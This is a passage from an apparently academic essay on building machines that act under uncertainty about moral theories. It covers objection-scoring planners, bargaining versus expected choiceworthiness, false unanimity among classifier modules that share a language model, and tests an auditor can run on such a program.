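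The idea is to imagine looking back on a plan from each possible outcome. Suppose a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, it can later regret passing up the chance to save lives. If it does the research and fails, it has less to regret, because the risk was reasonable when it decided.

A plan's outcome faces an objection if, on some theory, another plan could have led to a better outcome and also had better prospects from the start. Objections from a lower-ranked theory do not count if a higher-ranked theory favours the original plan. The program multiplies the number of objections to each outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. It chooses the plan with the lowest total, using cost to break ties.

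In the test case, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. One theory considers only Hal's welfare and the other only Carla's. When the two theories have equal rank, the program chooses theft, with a score of 0.109. When Carla's theory has priority, Hal has to wait at home. Adding a third theory of equal rank, an absolute ban on stealing, raises the score to 0.237, but the program still chooses theft.

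In another run, a theory that permits theft with compensation replaced the ban. Hal then left Carla as much money as he could, and the score was 0.147. Kolker and colleagues regard this as a partial recovery. But that run also ranked Carla's theory lower, and that change alone had reduced the original score from 0.109 to zero, so the effect of compensation is unclear.

They don't discuss unanimous favourites, but their definitions imply that the program will choose a plan with the best prospects on every theory if one is available. No other plan has better prospects on any theory, so no objections count against the favourite and it scores zero. Any plan with worse prospects on some theory must have at least one possible outcome that is worse than one of the favourite's. That outcome counts against that plan, so it scores above zero.

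The exception is that the program discards plans whose expected cost exceeds a budget, which is the amount the machine may spend on morality before reaching its ordinary goal. The budget has a reasonable purpose, since without it a program that manages a firm's investments might donate to charity until the firm went bankrupt. But it can also rule out a plan that every theory ranks first.

The program solved each version of Hal's problem in less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, but the problem is small, with 286 combinations of situation and time. Kolker and colleagues expect the computation to grow exponentially and recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

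### Fallbacks for disagreement

If the fallback always respects unanimous favourites, a separate check for unanimity will not change what the machine does. The check is still worth having because it identifies the decisions a designer can defend with the fewest assumptions, namely those that don't depend on credences, exchange rates or rankings of theories.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness is a natural fallback if the theories share a unit. Otherwise, the result can depend on an arbitrary scale, as in the choice between going up and going down. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same problem in their simplest trolley case, where multiplying the deontological theory's values by ten strongly affected what the agent did.

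With bargaining, a careless choice of disagreement point can cause similar trouble. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, who awards grants and has credence in two versions of utilitarianism. One counts all sentient animals and the other counts only humans. Suppose that he has equal credence in them, and that the disagreement point is the worst available result on each theory. The last two columns give the product of the gains before and after someone submits a fourth application, for pointless experiments on rats:

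| Grant | All animals count | Only humans count | Three applications | Four applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 | 0 × 10 = 0 | 60 × 10 = 600 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 | 10 × 0 = 0 | 70 × 0 = 0 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 | 5 × 9 = 45 | 65 × 9 = 585 |
| Rat experiments | −50 | 0 | | 0 × 0 = 0 |

With three applications, Abdullah funds disease eradication. Adding a fourth, for the rat experiments, lowers the worst result on the first theory from 10 to −50, so he funds the cash transfers instead, although nobody would ever fund the experiments. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that he can avoid this change by ignoring dominated options when he sets the disagreement point. A machine may also have a more natural disagreement point than a person, which is what it does when its program stops. A care robot might stand still, which is a reasonable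 baseline in most situations but not while a patient is choking.

Bargaining and maximising expected choiceworthiness often agree. Suppose one option is worth 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, another is worth 0 on the first and 1 on the second, and a compromise is worth 0.7 on both. With the worst results as the disagreement point, bargaining selects the compromise whenever credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. Maximising expected choiceworthiness does the same if the numbers share a unit. At a credence of 0.8, maximising expected choiceworthiness selects the first option, while bargaining selects a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the compromise and a one-third chance of the first option.

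Some designers will object to the lottery. Kolker and colleagues exclude random plans from their system, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. Repeating the lottery can also be dangerous. Suppose a machine picks a theory at random for each decision, in proportion to its credences, and a theory with 0.1% credence favours shutting down the internet forever. After 1,000 decisions in which a shutdown is possible, there is a 63% chance that the machine has shut the internet down.

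Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. One reason is that bargaining's recommendations can depend on whether the agent treats several decisions together or separately, as with Jenny. This matters for machines because programmers usually divide a task into small decisions for reasons unrelated to ethics.

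The third fallback is to ask a person. Baum and Slavkovik list seeking human input separately from postponing action, and a robot can do either without the other. It can ask for help while it continues to keep a patient comfortable, or postpone a decision without telling anyone. Asking also takes people's time. If a robot makes 200 morally significant choices a day and its theories agree on 90% of them, it would send the other 20 to its supervisor.

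A designer should include asking a person among the options from the start, not only as a fallback. Calling a nurse is one way to do this, and all three of the care robot's theories rank it first when it is available. A sensible procedure is then to check for unanimity, discard dominated options if there is none, and calculate a compromise only if nobody can answer in time.

Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who built some of the earliest ethical advice programs, propose a stricter limit of confining machines to cases where ethicists agree. According to Takeshita and colleagues, the Andersons' medical advisor learned from principles that ethicists had proposed.

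The Andersons' limit depends on agreement among ethicists, whereas the unanimous-endorsement rule depends on agreement among moral theories. Ethicists can agree about a case without sharing a theory, and they can notice an option that a program has left out. But they have to do this in advance, for kinds of cases they can foresee, while a machine can check its theories whenever it has to choose. The two approaches could be combined if ethicists approved a kind of task for a machine, and the machine stopped to ask whenever its theories disagreed within that task. This would suit a care robot better than a firefighting robot, which may have nobody to ask.

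### Faulty modules and false unanimity

The software may report that the theories agree when they actually disagree. Suppose three modules each report whether a different theory favours option A or option B. Each module correctly reports its theory's verdict 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. In one case, two of the theories favour A and one favours B.

The modules all report A if the first two are right and the third is wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. They all report B if the first two are wrong and the third is right, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. So the modules agree 9% of the time even though the theories are split. In general, if each module has accuracy *q*, the probability of this false agreement is *q*(1 − *q*). Raising accuracy to 99% lowers it to about 1%.

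When the theories really do agree, the modules report unanimity 73% of the time. How far one can trust such a report therefore depends on how often the theories agree:

| Choices on which the theories agree | Reports of unanimity | Share of those reports that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67% of choices | 1% |
| 50% | 41% of choices | 11% |
| 10% | 15% of choices | 53% |

Reports of unanimity are least reliable for the kinds of choices where theories usually conflict. In the last row, more than half of these reports are false, even though every module is 90% accurate.

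The calculation also assumes that the modules make independent errors, which is optimistic if they share a language model. Takeshita and colleagues made all three of their modules by further training the same model, DeBERTa, on different sets of examples. Any tendency the model already had, such as treating anything illegal as wrong, could remain in all three.

Suppose that in 10% of cases the underlying model's own preference overrides all three theories, and is equally likely to be for A or B. In the other cases the modules make independent errors, at a rate that keeps each module's overall accuracy at 90%. When the theories are split, all three modules report the same option about 15% of the time, up from 9%. When the theories agree, all three modules report the wrong option about 5% of the time, up from 0.1%. Checking each module's accuracy separately would not reveal either increase.

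A shared error makes false unanimity more likely when it biases all the modules towards the same answer. But if a confusing description led all three modules to mix up A and B, a two-to-one split would stay two-to-one, with the majority reversed. Using different language models for different theories should help, but perhaps not much if the models were trained on similar texts.

Takeshita and colleagues tested their modules on everyday moral judgments, where guessing would be right half the time. The utilitarian module matched the accepted answer in 76.5% of cases, the deontological one in 71.5% and the virtue-ethics one in 77.1%. The combined system reached 82.3%. They do not report how often all three modules agreed. If each case has two possible answers, the accuracy figures are consistent with agreement in anywhere from 25% to 94% of cases, or about 44% if the modules' errors were independent.

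Even the true rate would have measured only how often the modules agreed, not how often the theories do. People without specialist training in ethics wrote the training examples. The ratings in the utilitarian examples reflected the well-being of only the person in each sentence, whereas utilitarianism counts the well-being of everyone an act affects. A module trained on them might rate a theft as acceptable because it pleases the thief. Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also asked three doctoral students in philosophy to check a small sample of the modules' outputs, and the students judged most of them appropriate to the corresponding theories.

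Neither Ecoffet and Lehman nor Kolker and colleagues report how often the theories agree. A rate from their environments would be a poor guide to hospitals or homes, because the researchers designed those environments to make theories conflict. A developer who wants to rely on unanimity should measure how often the theories agree on a sample of the choices the machine will face. People who know each theory well would have to rank the options by hand, so that the developer could check the modules' rankings against theirs.

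### Tests for an auditor

An auditor who can run the program and read its records can test most of these weaknesses directly by changing one thing at a time:

| What the auditor does | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Gives the program cases with a unanimous favourite, then changes the credences and rescales the theories' values | It chooses the favourite every time |
| Uses cases where experts have established that the theories are split | It reports no unanimity |
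| Adds an option that every theory ranks last | The choice stays the same |
| Reverses the order of the options | The choice stays the same, unless the options were tied |
| Replaces the forecast with another | Every theory's ranking uses the new forecast |
| Removes a unanimous favourite from the list | The record shows a shorter list, and the program checks for unanimity again |
| Sets up a task with two steps | The program never takes a first step that is pointless given its own second step |
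| Recalculates a past decision from the record | The result and the deciding step match the record |

A program that fails the first test violates the unanimous-endorsement rule. Failing the third suggests the kind of problem that affected Abdullah's grants, though some fallbacks will fail it by design. Variance voting is one of them, as the doomsday case showed, so a developer who uses it should say so in advance.

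The second test needs a fairly large sample. If the modules are independent and 90% accurate, 300 split cases should produce about 27 false reports of unanimity. If they produce none, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate of false reports for cases of that kind is below about 1%.

The auditor can also check for a shared leaning by giving the underlying language model the same cases without mentioning any theory. If the modules' mistakes mostly match the model's answers, the modules are probably repeating the model's own leaning instead of applying their theories, and the auditor should treat their agreement as weaker evidence than three independent verdicts.
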